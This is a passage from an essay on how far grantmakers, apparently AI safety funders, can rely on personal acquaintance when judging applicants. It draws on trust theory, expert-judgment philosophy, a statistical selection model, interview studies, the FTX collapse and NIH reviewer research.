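How much a funder can learn from knowing someone depends on what the funder wants to find out. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier work on why people trust one another and reduced it to three judgments about the other person. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable.

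A funder needs a researcher with ability and integrity, someone who can do the work and will report it honestly when the result is disappointing. Benevolence fits less well, because here it means goodwill toward the funder, like a mentor's toward a protégé, and a researcher can be devoted to a grantmaker without doing anyone else much good. The funder wants someone who cares about the purpose of the grant, which belongs under integrity, where Mayer and colleagues also put shared values.

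They also proposed that the weight of the three judgments changes as a relationship develops. Integrity matters most early on, because people can learn about it from third parties and by watching from a distance. Benevolence gains influence later, as direct dealings provide evidence about it. They did not test these theoretical propositions. But if the propositions are right, a funder learns more about an applicant's benevolence as their friendship continues, although benevolence is the quality that matters least to a grant. The funder's trust can then keep rising even if the funder learns nothing new about the applicant's research.

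### What a colleague sees and a CV leaves out

Knowing a researcher personally is probably most useful for judging their integrity. A track record can show ability, at least where others in the field can judge the work, but it shows little about how the researcher behaved while doing it.

Suppose a researcher spends four months on a method for detecting deception in AI systems, and a colleague then finds a flaw in the test data. The researcher might rerun everything and tell the people who had already cited the early results, or might keep the headline figure and mention the flaw in an appendix. The colleague would know which of these happened, but a stranger reading the paper may not be able to tell.

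Dropping a bad idea is even harder to see from outside. A researcher who sensibly abandons a project after six weeks publishes nothing from it, and so looks less productive than one who stubbornly pursues it for two years and may get three publications out of it. Anyone who worked in the same office would have seen the difference several times, whereas a single episode could be luck or a bad month.

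It is also useful to know how people act when they think nobody important is watching, but funders are badly placed to find out. Nearly everyone who talks to a grantmaker hopes for money, as Karnofsky pointed out, so grantmakers mostly see people on their best behavior. A grantmaker learns more about someone from time spent together as fellow students or junior colleagues, before the grantmaker had money to give, than from the same number of hours at conferences since.

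How someone knows a researcher also matters, because ability is specific to a domain. A former housemate may know very well whether the researcher keeps promises but have no idea whether they can design an experiment.

### Judging an expert without being one

When two researchers disagree, an outsider can try to settle the question or work out which of them is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this choice, which resembles the one between Karnofsky's project-based and people-based approaches. The outsider is unlikely to settle the question, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) therefore asked what evidence a novice could have for believing one expert over another. He listed five sources: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials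 from people qualified to assess them, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A novice usually cannot check an expert's premises, but if one expert can answer every objection and a rival can answer none, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Karnofsky got this kind of evidence from the staff member who had already thought through his objections. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies can come from practice at debating rather than from knowledge. A funder who knows someone well can more easily tell the difference, because the funder has heard them argue unprepared.

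The agreement of other experts is less useful than it looks. Suppose that one expert, X, believes some claim, and the novice then learns that a second expert, Y, believes it too. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false:

P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false)

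A devoted follower fails this test, and so does anyone else who would go along with X equally often either way. References for a grant work similarly. Suppose a funder thinks one applicant in five is strong, and referees endorse 80 percent of strong applicants and 40 percent of weak ones. One endorsement raises the chance that the applicant is strong from 20 to 33 percent. A second, independent endorsement raises it to 50 percent, but if the second referee is only repeating the first, it stays at 33 percent. In a small field where most people know one another, five favorable references may contain little more information than one.

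Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can distort judgment. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing people helps a funder spot such interests, for example that a referee and an applicant are about to start an organization together. The funder's own friendship with an applicant is also an interest, and it is harder to correct for.

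Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use them even in fields where they cannot judge claims themselves, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some knowledge that the novice lacks.

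In parts of AI safety, a funder can check a researcher's past claims. For example, anyone can now check a 2024 prediction of what AI systems would be able to do by 2026. But it may be years before anyone can test an argument that a certain training method would keep a far more capable system honest.

Knowing someone gives a funder more of the evidence on Goldman's list, though acquaintance is not itself on the list. A funder who has worked with someone has heard more of their arguments, knows more about their interests, and has seen how their small predictions and decisions turned out, most of which were never written down. But the funder still has to evaluate this evidence. According to Goldman, who draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, scientists often judge their peers by comparing the peers' opinions with their own. This works reasonably well in a field with settled results, but in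 a pre-paradigmatic field, a grantmaker who does it may mostly be measuring how far the person agrees with them. A funder can therefore learn a great deal about a person's honesty from two years in the same office, but much less about whether their research is any good.

### Equal applicants, unequal chances

A simple model shows that if knowing researchers helps a funder judge the quality of their work, a completely fair funder will support acquaintances more often than strangers, even if the two groups are equally good.

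Suppose a funder knows some applicants and not others, and quality in both groups follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The funder cannot see quality, so it forms an impression, or score, equal to quality plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, which is 1 / (1 + error variance). Suppose reliability is 0.8 for applicants the funder knows and 0.4 for the others, so the error variances are 0.25 and 1.5.

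A sensible funder discounts a very high score, because it probably reflects both quality and lucky error. The best estimate of quality is the score multiplied by its reliability, so a score of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.6 for a known applicant and 0.8 for an unknown one.

Suppose the funder supports everyone whose estimated quality exceeds 1. In each group, the variance of the estimates equals their reliability, so the standard deviation is √0.8 = 0.89 for known applicants and √0.4 = 0.63 for unknown ones. The cutoff is therefore 1.12 standard deviations above the mean for known applicants and 1.58 for unknown ones. Under a normal distribution, 13.2 percent of known applicants and 5.7 percent of unknown ones exceed the cutoff, although 15.9 percent of each group have a true quality above 1.

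Even a funder who favors nobody has too little information about most of the strong strangers to tell them apart from the average ones. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes the same mechanism in a similar model, where candidates with noisier evaluations differ less from one another in expected quality.

The reliabilities are invented, and they favor personal acquaintance. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.25, which is within the range for the Norwegian funders, the average of two reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.4. Reaching 0.8 takes twelve reviewers, so knowing an applicant would have to be as informative as twelve reviews to be that reliable.

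*Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996) gives the general result. Suppose an employer can judge applicants from their own group more accurately, but does not prefer them and knows that the groups are equally good. If the employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that person will probably share the employer's background. The gap between known and unknown applicants widens as selection gets stricter. If the bar in the funding example were 2 instead of 1, the funder would support 1.27 percent of known applicants and 0.08 percent of unknown ones, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

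Cornell and Welch predict that this is more likely to happen, and to last, where quality matters a lot but is hard to observe. Pre-paradigmatic research fits that description closely. In *A Hypothesis Regarding the Origins of Ethnic Discrimination*, Cornell (1995) suggested that judgments might be more accurate within a group because people may be able to tell when someone is about to behave opportunistically only if that person is similar to them. If that hypothesis is right, a funder would find it harder to judge the integrity of people from other backgrounds, even after spending equal time with them.

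The gap depends on the funder discounting unreliable scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision-maker who does not know that scores are noisier for one group and takes them all at face value. In the funding example, that funder would support anyone with a score above 1, which is 18.6 percent of known applicants and 26.4 percent of unknown ones, because larger errors push more of the unknown applicants' scores above 1. But the unknown applicants it funded would have an average quality of only 0.78, below the standard the funder thought it was applying.

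So a funder that supports its acquaintances twice as often as strangers may not be biased toward them. Under the model's original rule, the known applicants it supports have an average quality of 1.45, against 1.27 for the unknown ones. A funder that compared these averages could easily conclude that it happens to know better applicants, when the difference comes only from having better information about them.

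### When a few successes do most of the good

In this example, an applicant with quality 2 is only twice as valuable as one with quality 1. In hits-based giving, the value of a grant is assumed to rise much more steeply with quality, for example as exp(quality). An applicant with quality 2 then does 7.4 times as much good as one with quality 0, and an applicant with quality 3 does 20 times as much.

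Uncertainty about an applicant now raises their expected value, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Suppose one applicant certainly has quality 1, and another is equally likely to have quality 0 or 2. Their average quality is the same, but the first applicant's value is exp(1) = 2.7, while the second's is on average (1 + 7.4) / 2 = 4.2.

For a normal distribution, the expected value is exp(estimated quality + remaining variance / 2). The remaining variance is 1 minus the reliability, or 0.2 for known applicants and 0.6 for unknown ones. A known applicant at the bar, with an estimated quality of 1, has an expected value of exp(1 + 0.1) = 3.0. An unknown applicant reaches the same expected value with an estimated quality of 0.8, since 0.8 + 0.3 is also 1.1. If the funder requires the same expected value from both groups, it supports 10.3 percent of unknown applicants,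 and the gap between the groups falls from 7.5 percentage points to 2.9.

This is a mild version of hits-based giving. The best tenth of applicants account for 39 percent of the potential good under exp(quality) and 76 percent under exp(2 × quality), and the second figure is closer to what Karnofsky has in mind. With the steeper function, the bar for unknown applicants falls to 0.6, and the funder supports them more often than it supports people it knows.

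| How value depends on quality | Bar for unknown applicants | Known applicants funded | Unknown applicants funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 1.0 | 13.2% | 5.7% |
| exp(quality) | 0.8 | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| exp(2 × quality) | 0.6 | 13.2% | 17.1% |

The hits argument therefore partly undercuts the preference for familiar applicants. The main advantage of an acquaintance is that the funder can be surer about them, but a hits-based funder has said it does not need to be sure. Defending a risky portfolio by appealing to hits conflicts with choosing the familiar applicant as the safer bet.

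This correction only partly undercuts the preference for known applicants, because it weakens as the funder becomes more selective. With a bar of 2 for known applicants and value growing as exp(quality), the funder still supports known applicants nearly six times as often. The number of grants also grows in the table. If the groups are the same size and the funder makes only as many grants as in the first row, the bars under exp(quality) rise to about 1.1 for known applicants and 0.9 for unknown ones, and the funder supports 11.0 percent and 7.8 percent of them, respectively.

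Funders still benefit from learning more about their applicants. In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) prove that when a selector fills a fixed number of places, reducing the error in its scores never lowers the share of those chosen who exceed any given standard of quality. This holds however steeply value rises with quality, so hits-based funders benefit too. When a selector instead accepts everyone who scores above a fixed bar, more error can sometimes raise the average quality of those selected. But if quality and error are normally distributed and unrelated, this happens only when an error-free selector would accept more than about 80 percent of applicants, and few grantmakers accept that many. A funder should give strangers credit for the chance that they are exceptional, and should also try to find out whether they are.

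### What the model leaves out

Since exp(quality) is never negative, the worst grant in the model can only waste money. A real grant can do harm, for instance by paying for a technique that makes dangerous systems easier to build, or by putting someone dishonest in charge of an organization that others depend on. If the worst grants do more harm than the best ones do good, uncertainty can become a reason to hold strangers to a higher standard. Knowing the applicant then matters more, particularly for judging integrity. This concern is much greater for a grant to found an institution than for one that pays a graduate student to run experiments for six months.

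The model also leaves out the work of getting information. A funder learns about an acquaintance in the course of working with them, whereas learning as much about a stranger means reading papers, phoning former colleagues and perhaps setting a trial task. That may be too much work for a $30,000 grant, but hardly for a $3 million one. If funders relied on acquaintance only because investigating strangers takes so much work, they would rely on it less as grants got larger.

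The researchers a funder knows and those it doesn't may also differ in quality. People in a funder's circle may have passed some earlier selection to get there, or they may just live in the right city. Strong researchers outside the circle may stop applying if they expect to be rejected, and the funder would then never see them.

The model's most important assumption is that the funder knows how reliable its own judgment is. If the funder believes its impressions of acquaintances have a reliability of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.4, it will support 21.5 percent of them. The average quality of those it supports will be 0.86, which is below the bar, and the funder would have done better to treat its acquaintances as strangers.

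### Learning from a first grant

A funder can also make a small grant to find out whether to make a larger one. In the earlier case, where value is proportional to quality and the bar is 1, a stranger with an estimated quality of 0.6 would not qualify for a full grant. But if a small trial grant raised the reliability of the funder's judgment from 0.4 to 0.8, the new estimate would clear the bar 26 percent of the time, and the funder could stop if it did not.

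The option of a full grant after the trial is worth 0.10 units of quality above the bar, averaged over all outcomes, including those where the funder stops. The funder expects this applicant to fall 0.4 short of the bar, so a trial one-tenth the size of the full grant has an expected loss of 0.04, and a trial about a quarter of the size breaks even. For an acquaintance with the same estimate, an equally informative trial would be worth only 0.01, because the funder has much less left to learn. So the value of learning, like the value of a possible hit, is higher for the stranger.

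Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a similar idea on real job applicants, and they mention research funding as another area where it might apply. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters who never met the applicants decided from their résumés whom to interview, and turned down about 95 percent.

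The team built two algorithms to make the same decision. They trained both on applications from 2016 and 2017, tried them on 39,947 from 2018 and early 2019, and updated them after every 100 applicants. One algorithm picked the people with the highest predicted chance of getting hired if the firm interviewed them. The other added a bonus for applicants who differed from those whose results it already had:

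score = predicted chance of hiring + 1.96 × uncertainty

It would therefore sometimes choose an unusual applicant over one of a familiar type who was predicted to do slightly better, partly to learn how unusual applicants turn out.

| | Interviewees the firm would hire | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm using predictions only | 32% | 4.2% |
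| Algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms chose much better than the recruiters by this measure. The one that relied on predictions alone more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the one with the bonus more than doubled it with little loss of quality.

The firm had interviewed only some of the applicants the algorithms chose, so Li and colleagues estimated how the others would have done from similar applicants it had interviewed. This could overstate the algorithms' performance if recruiters used information missing from the data to screen out weak applicants. The team found no sign of that. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those who passed strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those who passed lenient ones.

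The study gives stronger evidence that exploring does little harm than that it helps. Neither algorithm showed visible signs of learning over the 16 months. The benefit of exploring appeared in simulations, where the team made one group of applicants improve steadily during 2018. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner because it had been selecting people from that group for interviews all along, while the other had selected few of them and so had little data to correct its estimates. A funder that supports only people like its past grantees would likewise be slow to notice if the strongest new researchers began to come from somewhere else.

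Unlike most funders of young fields, the firm could also find out soon after an interview whether an applicant was good, because it counted applicants as good if it made them an offer and they accepted. A grantmaker can easily make a small grant to a stranger, but in a pre-paradigmatic field it may be unable to tell afterwards whether the research was good. It would still learn whether the researcher met deadlines, answered criticism and admitted mistakes, but it already knows much the same things about its acquaintances.

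## How familiarity gets mistaken for competence

In the model of known and unknown applicants, a funder is as likely to underrate the people it knows as to overrate them. Critics of personal trust think instead that knowing people usually raises a funder's opinion of them, and makes the funder surer of that opinion, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

### Liking a colleague

Funders like many of the people they know, and this may affect how they judge those people's work. The evidence only partly supports this concern. In *When Competence Is Irrelevant*, Casciaro and Lobo (2008) studied how employees at a computer technology start-up, an academic institution and a large information technology company choose colleagues to work with. A colleague's competence hardly affected the choice when employees disliked that person, but it mattered more when they liked them.

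This finding gives some support to relying on personal trust. If grantmakers behave like these employees, those who like several researchers will pay close attention to which of them is most able. But the employees seemed to draw on a colleague's knowledge only if they actively liked the colleague; not disliking them wasn't enough. Grantmakers who did the same would overlook able people who are abrasive, and perhaps also people who have never had a chance to be likable.

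Casciaro and Lobo came closer to the critics' claim in a follow-up, *Affective Primacy in Intraorganizational Task Networks*. They collected data from a small organization over three years and found that enjoying a colleague's company influenced how useful people later thought that colleague was to their work. New working relationships grew mainly out of excitement and much less out of milder pleasure, which may matter for grantmakers who meet someone exciting at a conference. But a well-liked colleague may really be more useful, because people help their friends, and a colleague can be useful without being especially skilled.

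### Twenty minutes of conversation

In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of interviews in which interviewers asked whatever they liked. After medical school and another year of training, these students had done about as well as the students the school had first chosen.

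In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson retell this story and ask whether such interviews are merely useless or do harm. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's earlier grades and that these were the best single predictor. Most also made a prediction about a second student, whom they had only read about.

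Earlier grades alone correlated with the actual results at 0.65. The interviewers' predictions correlated at 0.61 for students they had not met and 0.31 for students they had met, so they would have been more accurate if they had used the earlier grades as their predictions.

In about a third of the interviews, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully after a break halfway through, and instead answered yes or no by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The answers were therefore close to random, yet these interviews went on as normally as the others. Interviewers then rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that they had learned something valuable. Those who got random answers averaged 3.31, against 3.00 for those who got truthful yes-or-no answers. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that random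 answers made interviewers less confident.

Dana and colleagues think people can build a coherent story out of almost anything an interviewee does. They describe a panel that offered a woman a job on the spot and afterwards admired how composed she had been for someone who had arrived 25 minutes late. She had the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early.

The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they create false confidence. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recordings of interviews, and their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (a correlation of 0.28) as without one (0.26). Earlier grades predicted this group's results less well than in the first experiment, with a correlation of only 0.37, so there was less useful evidence for an interview to distract from. Funders of a pre-paradigmatic field are probably closer to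 this situation, since they rarely have anything as informative as a grade average. Talking with applicants may reduce their accuracy only slightly but still make them much too confident. When Dana and colleagues described the first experiment to 169 other students, 57 percent expected better predictions after a random interview than after none.

Defenders of personal trust can fairly reply that two years in the same office is very different from 20 minutes of conversation, because a colleague has time to discover that a first impression was wrong. But this applies only to people a funder has worked with. Knowing someone from conferences, dinners and shared friends mostly means having had many unstructured interviews with them.

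### Agreement and repeated praise

Goldman observed that scientists often judge their peers by comparing opinions. A funder who fears deceptive AI systems may likewise think a researcher is sensible for sharing that fear, before seeing any of the researcher's work. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, considers what would follow if this were the only way to judge expertise. People could never recognize anyone wiser than themselves, because they would count every disagreement against the other person.

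Nguyen thinks people can escape this limit by noticing how they came to agree. One person may keep making arguments that change the other's mind on reflection, explain an intuition far better than the person who first had it, or point out details that the other missed and then sees are important. Each is evidence of better judgment, not just similar opinions. A funder can therefore ask which of its views a trusted researcher has changed. If the researcher has changed none, the funder may have learned only that the two of them agree.

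Similar opinions also make references look stronger than they are. In the earlier example, one endorsement raised the chance that an applicant was strong to 33 percent, and five independent endorsements would raise it to 89 percent. If the five only repeat one another, the chance stays at 33 percent, but a funder who hears the same praise five times will probably feel surer than that.

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people's confidence often depends on whether their information is consistent, and much less on whether it is good. As a result, people become too confident when weak evidence is repeated. Friends who discuss an applicant over dinner can produce very consistent evidence, which can make them too confident about the applicant.

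Two references from the same circle can still both be useful. If one referee supervised the applicant's experiments and another shared an office with the applicant, they saw different things, even if they are friends. The funder needs to ask each referee what they saw for themselves and what they heard from the others.

### How people come to be known

A funder has to meet someone before coming to trust them, and people meet funders for reasons that have little to do with talent. Some live in the right city or went to a university with an active student group. Others joined the field when it was so small that everyone knew everyone else.

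Suppose two graduate students are equally able, but one lives near the funder's office, gets to know the staff, and wins a small grant. The grant pays for six months of research, which leads to a paper. Two years later, the funder compares the students' track records and finds that the student it knows has the stronger one. The comparison is accurate, but the grant caused the difference. Even a track record that anyone can inspect may reflect whom a funder happened to know at the start.

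This argument is based on how careers work and, unlike the one about interviews, has no experiment to support it. Defenders also rightly point out that people who joined a field before it offered money or prestige showed that they cared about its problems, and funders should give them credit for that. People who joined once the field could pay them should get less credit.

### Adding bias to the model

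In the unbiased model, a funder that supported everyone with an estimated quality above 1 funded 13.2 percent of the applicants it knew and 5.7 percent of those it didn't. Suppose acquaintance adds 0.3 to the funder's estimate of everyone it knows. Then anyone it knows with an unbiased estimate above 0.7 gets a grant. The cutoff for known applicants falls from 1.12 to 0.78 standard deviations above the mean, and the funder supports 21.7 percent of them. About 39 percent of those grants, (21.7 − 13.2) / 21.7, go to people the funder would have rejected without this bias.

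The people who receive these extra grants have an average quality of 0.84, not far below the bar of 1. But they lower the average for all grantees the funder knows from 1.45 to 1.21, slightly below the 1.27 average for strangers who get funded.

When money is limited, the bias reduces strangers' chances of getting a grant. If the two groups are the same size and the funder makes only as many grants as before, it has to raise its threshold to about 1.19. It then funds 15.9 percent of known applicants and 3.0 percent of unknown ones, so a stranger's chance falls by almost half.

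Defenders of trust-based funding can point out that proposals mislead funders too. A bias of 0.3 in the estimate for an acquaintance corresponds to 0.375 in the raw score, because the funder multiplies acquaintances' raw scores by their reliability of 0.8. Suppose polished proposals, perhaps written by language models, add the same 0.375 to every stranger's raw score. The funder multiplies strangers' scores by only 0.4, so the estimates for strangers rise by 0.15, which is enough to make 36 percent of the grants to strangers mistakes by the same standard.

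| | Funded without bias | Funded with bias | Share of those grants below the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants, bar of 1 | 13.2% | 21.7% | 39% |
| Known applicants, bar of 2 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 56% |
| Strangers with polished proposals, bar of 1 | 5.7% | 8.9% | 36% |

The middle row shows the risk for selective funders. Very few applicants truly clear a high bar, so those who clear it only because of a small bias soon outnumber them.

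A funder that knows about its bias can fully correct for it only if it overrates all its acquaintances equally. In that case, requiring an estimated quality of 1.3 from acquaintances would restore the original result exactly. But people like some of their friends more than others. Suppose the bias averages 0.3 but varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.3. After the correction, the funder still overrates its favorites and now underrates some of its other acquaintances. It supports 14.5 percent of known applicants, and those it supports have an average quality of 1.33, which is 0.06 higher than that of the funded strangers. Without bias, the difference would have been 0.18, so about two-thirds of the advantage is lost.

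A real funder would also have to find out how large its bias is. The figure of 0.3 is invented, and nobody can work out the true figure from their feelings about a friend.

### Why the mistake can last

People usually get better at judgments when they find out quickly which ones were wrong. Kahneman studied how intuition fails, while Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was remarkably good. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse can sense that a newborn has an infection before the blood test shows it, because infections produce early signs and the nurse soon learns which babies were ill.

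Choosing people rarely works like this. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, college admissions officers and people who select staff. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each one would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity". A grantmaker in a pre-paradigmatic field may never see such statistics.

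Feedback is sometimes misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A grant can likewise help bring about the success a funder predicted. A trusted researcher who gets three years of salary, two assistants and invitations to the right workshops will probably look more impressive at the end, and the funder may take this as proof of their own good judgment.

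Defenders are right that a grantmaker gets prompt feedback on some things, such as whether a grantee finished the work. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be expert at some parts of their job and poor at others. A grantmaker could easily become skilled at predicting who will finish a project without learning to predict whose projects are worthwhile. Skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same to the person who has them, so success at predicting who will finish can make a grantmaker trust hunches about whose projects are worthwhile.

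Nguyen describes how errors of this kind can grow in a "cognitive island", a subject in which only experts can recognize experts. Outsiders cannot test the results themselves, as they can when a mechanic fixes their car. They also cannot judge the subject through a neighboring field that they are able to test. Most people cannot check particle physics directly, but they can judge it this way because nuclear engineers depend on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen suggests morality and art as likely islands.

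On an island, people can fall into what Nguyen calls a "runaway echo chamber". They use their beliefs to choose the experts who check those beliefs, and nothing independent would reveal a mistake. Suppose a foundation chooses its first adviser because the adviser's view of the danger from AI seems right. The adviser recommends researchers who share that view. These researchers referee the next round of applications, and some become grantmakers. Even if the original view was wrong, every later choice makes it look better supported. This can happen when everyone involved is honest, careful and eager for criticism.

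The same process helps people who start out roughly right, because they pick good experts who make them better. Nguyen therefore rejects the view that expert advice on an island is useless. Open Philanthropy's early advisers may have set it on the right path, as a defender could argue, but a foundation on the wrong path would believe the same of its own advisers just as firmly. Listening to everyone equally doesn't solve the problem either. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, which Nguyen cites, this policy led people toward the truth only if more confident people were also more often right.

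Outsiders can check some of AI safety's experiments and forecasts, so the field is not a complete island but a near-island, which Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp". The danger of an echo chamber is greatest for the questions that are hardest to test, such as which research will matter for systems nobody has built yet. Those are also the questions on which funders most want to rely on people they trust.

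### Who vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried

Defenders of personal trust say that acquaintance reveals people's values as well as their ability. The best-documented test of this claim is the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded. A jury convicted him of fraud the next year, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

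William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes text messages from 2022 in which MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

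MacAskill's stated reason concerned Bankman-Fried's goals. A business partner would also want to know whether Bankman-Fried kept proper accounts and told investors the truth. Kahneman and Klein write that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Something like that may have happened here, though a text message is weak evidence of anyone's reasoning. MacAskill could have been right about the goals, because people can sincerely want to help humanity and still steal, especially if they think the good they will do excuses it. After the collapse, in *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill insisted that wanting to improve the world in no way justifies fraud. He also wrote that he had probably been wrong to consider worries about the misuse of effective altruist ideas speculative.

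Some of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had drawn different conclusions years earlier. In 2017 he had started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many of the firm's staff and early backers were effective altruists. In April 2018 four of its executives, who had prepared a document accusing him of misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain, asked him to resign. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. According to TIME's sources, many of them anonymous, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. The sources said the concerns were dismissed as typical start-up squabbles or one person's word against another's. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation,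 and Karnofsky did not respond.

The warnings look clearer now than they could have at the time. Nobody who gave a warning mentioned specific crimes or foresaw a fraud on this scale, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after the walkout. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a post by someone with personal experience of the events, describes a more favorable opinion of Bankman-Fried than TIME's quotations convey. The writer suspects the journalist picked the harshest remarks available.

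People who had worked beside Bankman-Fried noticed dishonesty and missing records within months, while MacAskill, who vouched for him, knew him as an old friend with the same ideals. Defenders of personal trust can cite this as support, because they distinguish working with someone from knowing them socially. But the former colleagues did not persuade the people who trusted him. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay, one of those colleagues, because of internal politics from her time at the Centre. If so, their feelings about her may have mattered more than what she had seen, much as dislike made competence irrelevant in the offices that Casciaro and Lobo studied. Although the leaders could have replied that the critics had all talked to one another, the critics had also quit their jobs over the matter, which people seldom do over a rumor.

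The case differs from a research grant in an important way because Bankman-Fried was giving the money. In 2022 his fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, including over $33 million to organizations connected to MacAskill. An applicant who wants $50,000 has no such influence over a grantmaker, so trust probably goes this badly wrong less often in ordinary grantmaking. Strangers didn't judge Bankman-Fried any better. Professional investors lost $1.7 billion, and celebrities who weren't his friends endorsed him.

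The case also cannot show how often trust in someone's values is misplaced. That would take a list of everyone the movement's leaders had vouched for, including those who turned out to be honest and so never made the news.

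## Studies that separate inside information from favoritism

A funder that supports its acquaintances more often than strangers may know more about them, or it may be favoring them. Favoritism means supporting a connected person beyond what the evaluator's information about quality justifies. Success rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because both would produce the same pattern. In the earlier model, better information alone led a fair funder to support known applicants more than twice as often as unknown ones.

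The natural check is to compare how the winners later perform, though this can miss a good deal of favoritism. If connected winners do better than the others, the evaluators probably made good use of what they knew, and if they do worse, the evaluators probably favored them. But if the funder in that model overrates everyone it knows by 0.2, the acquaintances it supports still have a slightly higher average quality than the strangers it supports, 1.29 against 1.27, so the funder seems to be using its knowledge well. Yet 29 percent of its grants to acquaintances go to people it would have rejected without the bias.

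To measure the effects of both inside information and favoritism, researchers need additional data, such as the quality of the rejected applicants or the opinions evaluators would have given if no money had depended on them. The best such studies are of medical research grants, Spanish professorships and small businesses in India.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, asked whether NIH reviewers judge work in their own area more accurately or only more favorably. Li's 2013 draft of the paper describes a design covering almost 100,000 applications, both funded and rejected.

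Knowledge and bias should affect funding in different ways. Reviewers who know a subject well help its strong applications and hurt its weak ones, because they can tell them apart. Reviewers who are merely partial to the subject help both. In simplified form, Li estimated this equation:

chance of funding = a + b × related + c × quality + d × related × quality

"Related" indicates whether a reviewer works in the applicant's area. If quality is measured relative to the average, b is the bias, meaning the advantage an average applicant gets from a related reviewer. The last term, d, reflects the reviewer's information, because it shows how much more closely funding follows quality when a related reviewer is present.

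Li first had to measure the quality of applications the NIH had rejected. This was possible because the NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often propose research they have nearly finished, and they publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li used the words in each application's title to match it to papers the same applicant published soon after the review, before any grant money could have affected them. Li then counted the citations to those papers.

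There was also a risk of mistaking merit for connection, since good scientists get cited more and so have more related reviewers. Li dealt with this by comparing two kinds of committee member. Each committee had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups had similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members had more influence. Suppose two reviewers on a committee have cited one applicant, and two others have cited another. The applicants are probably about equally good. If the first applicant's reviewers are permanent members and the second's are temporary, the first applicant has more powerful connections, more or less by chance.

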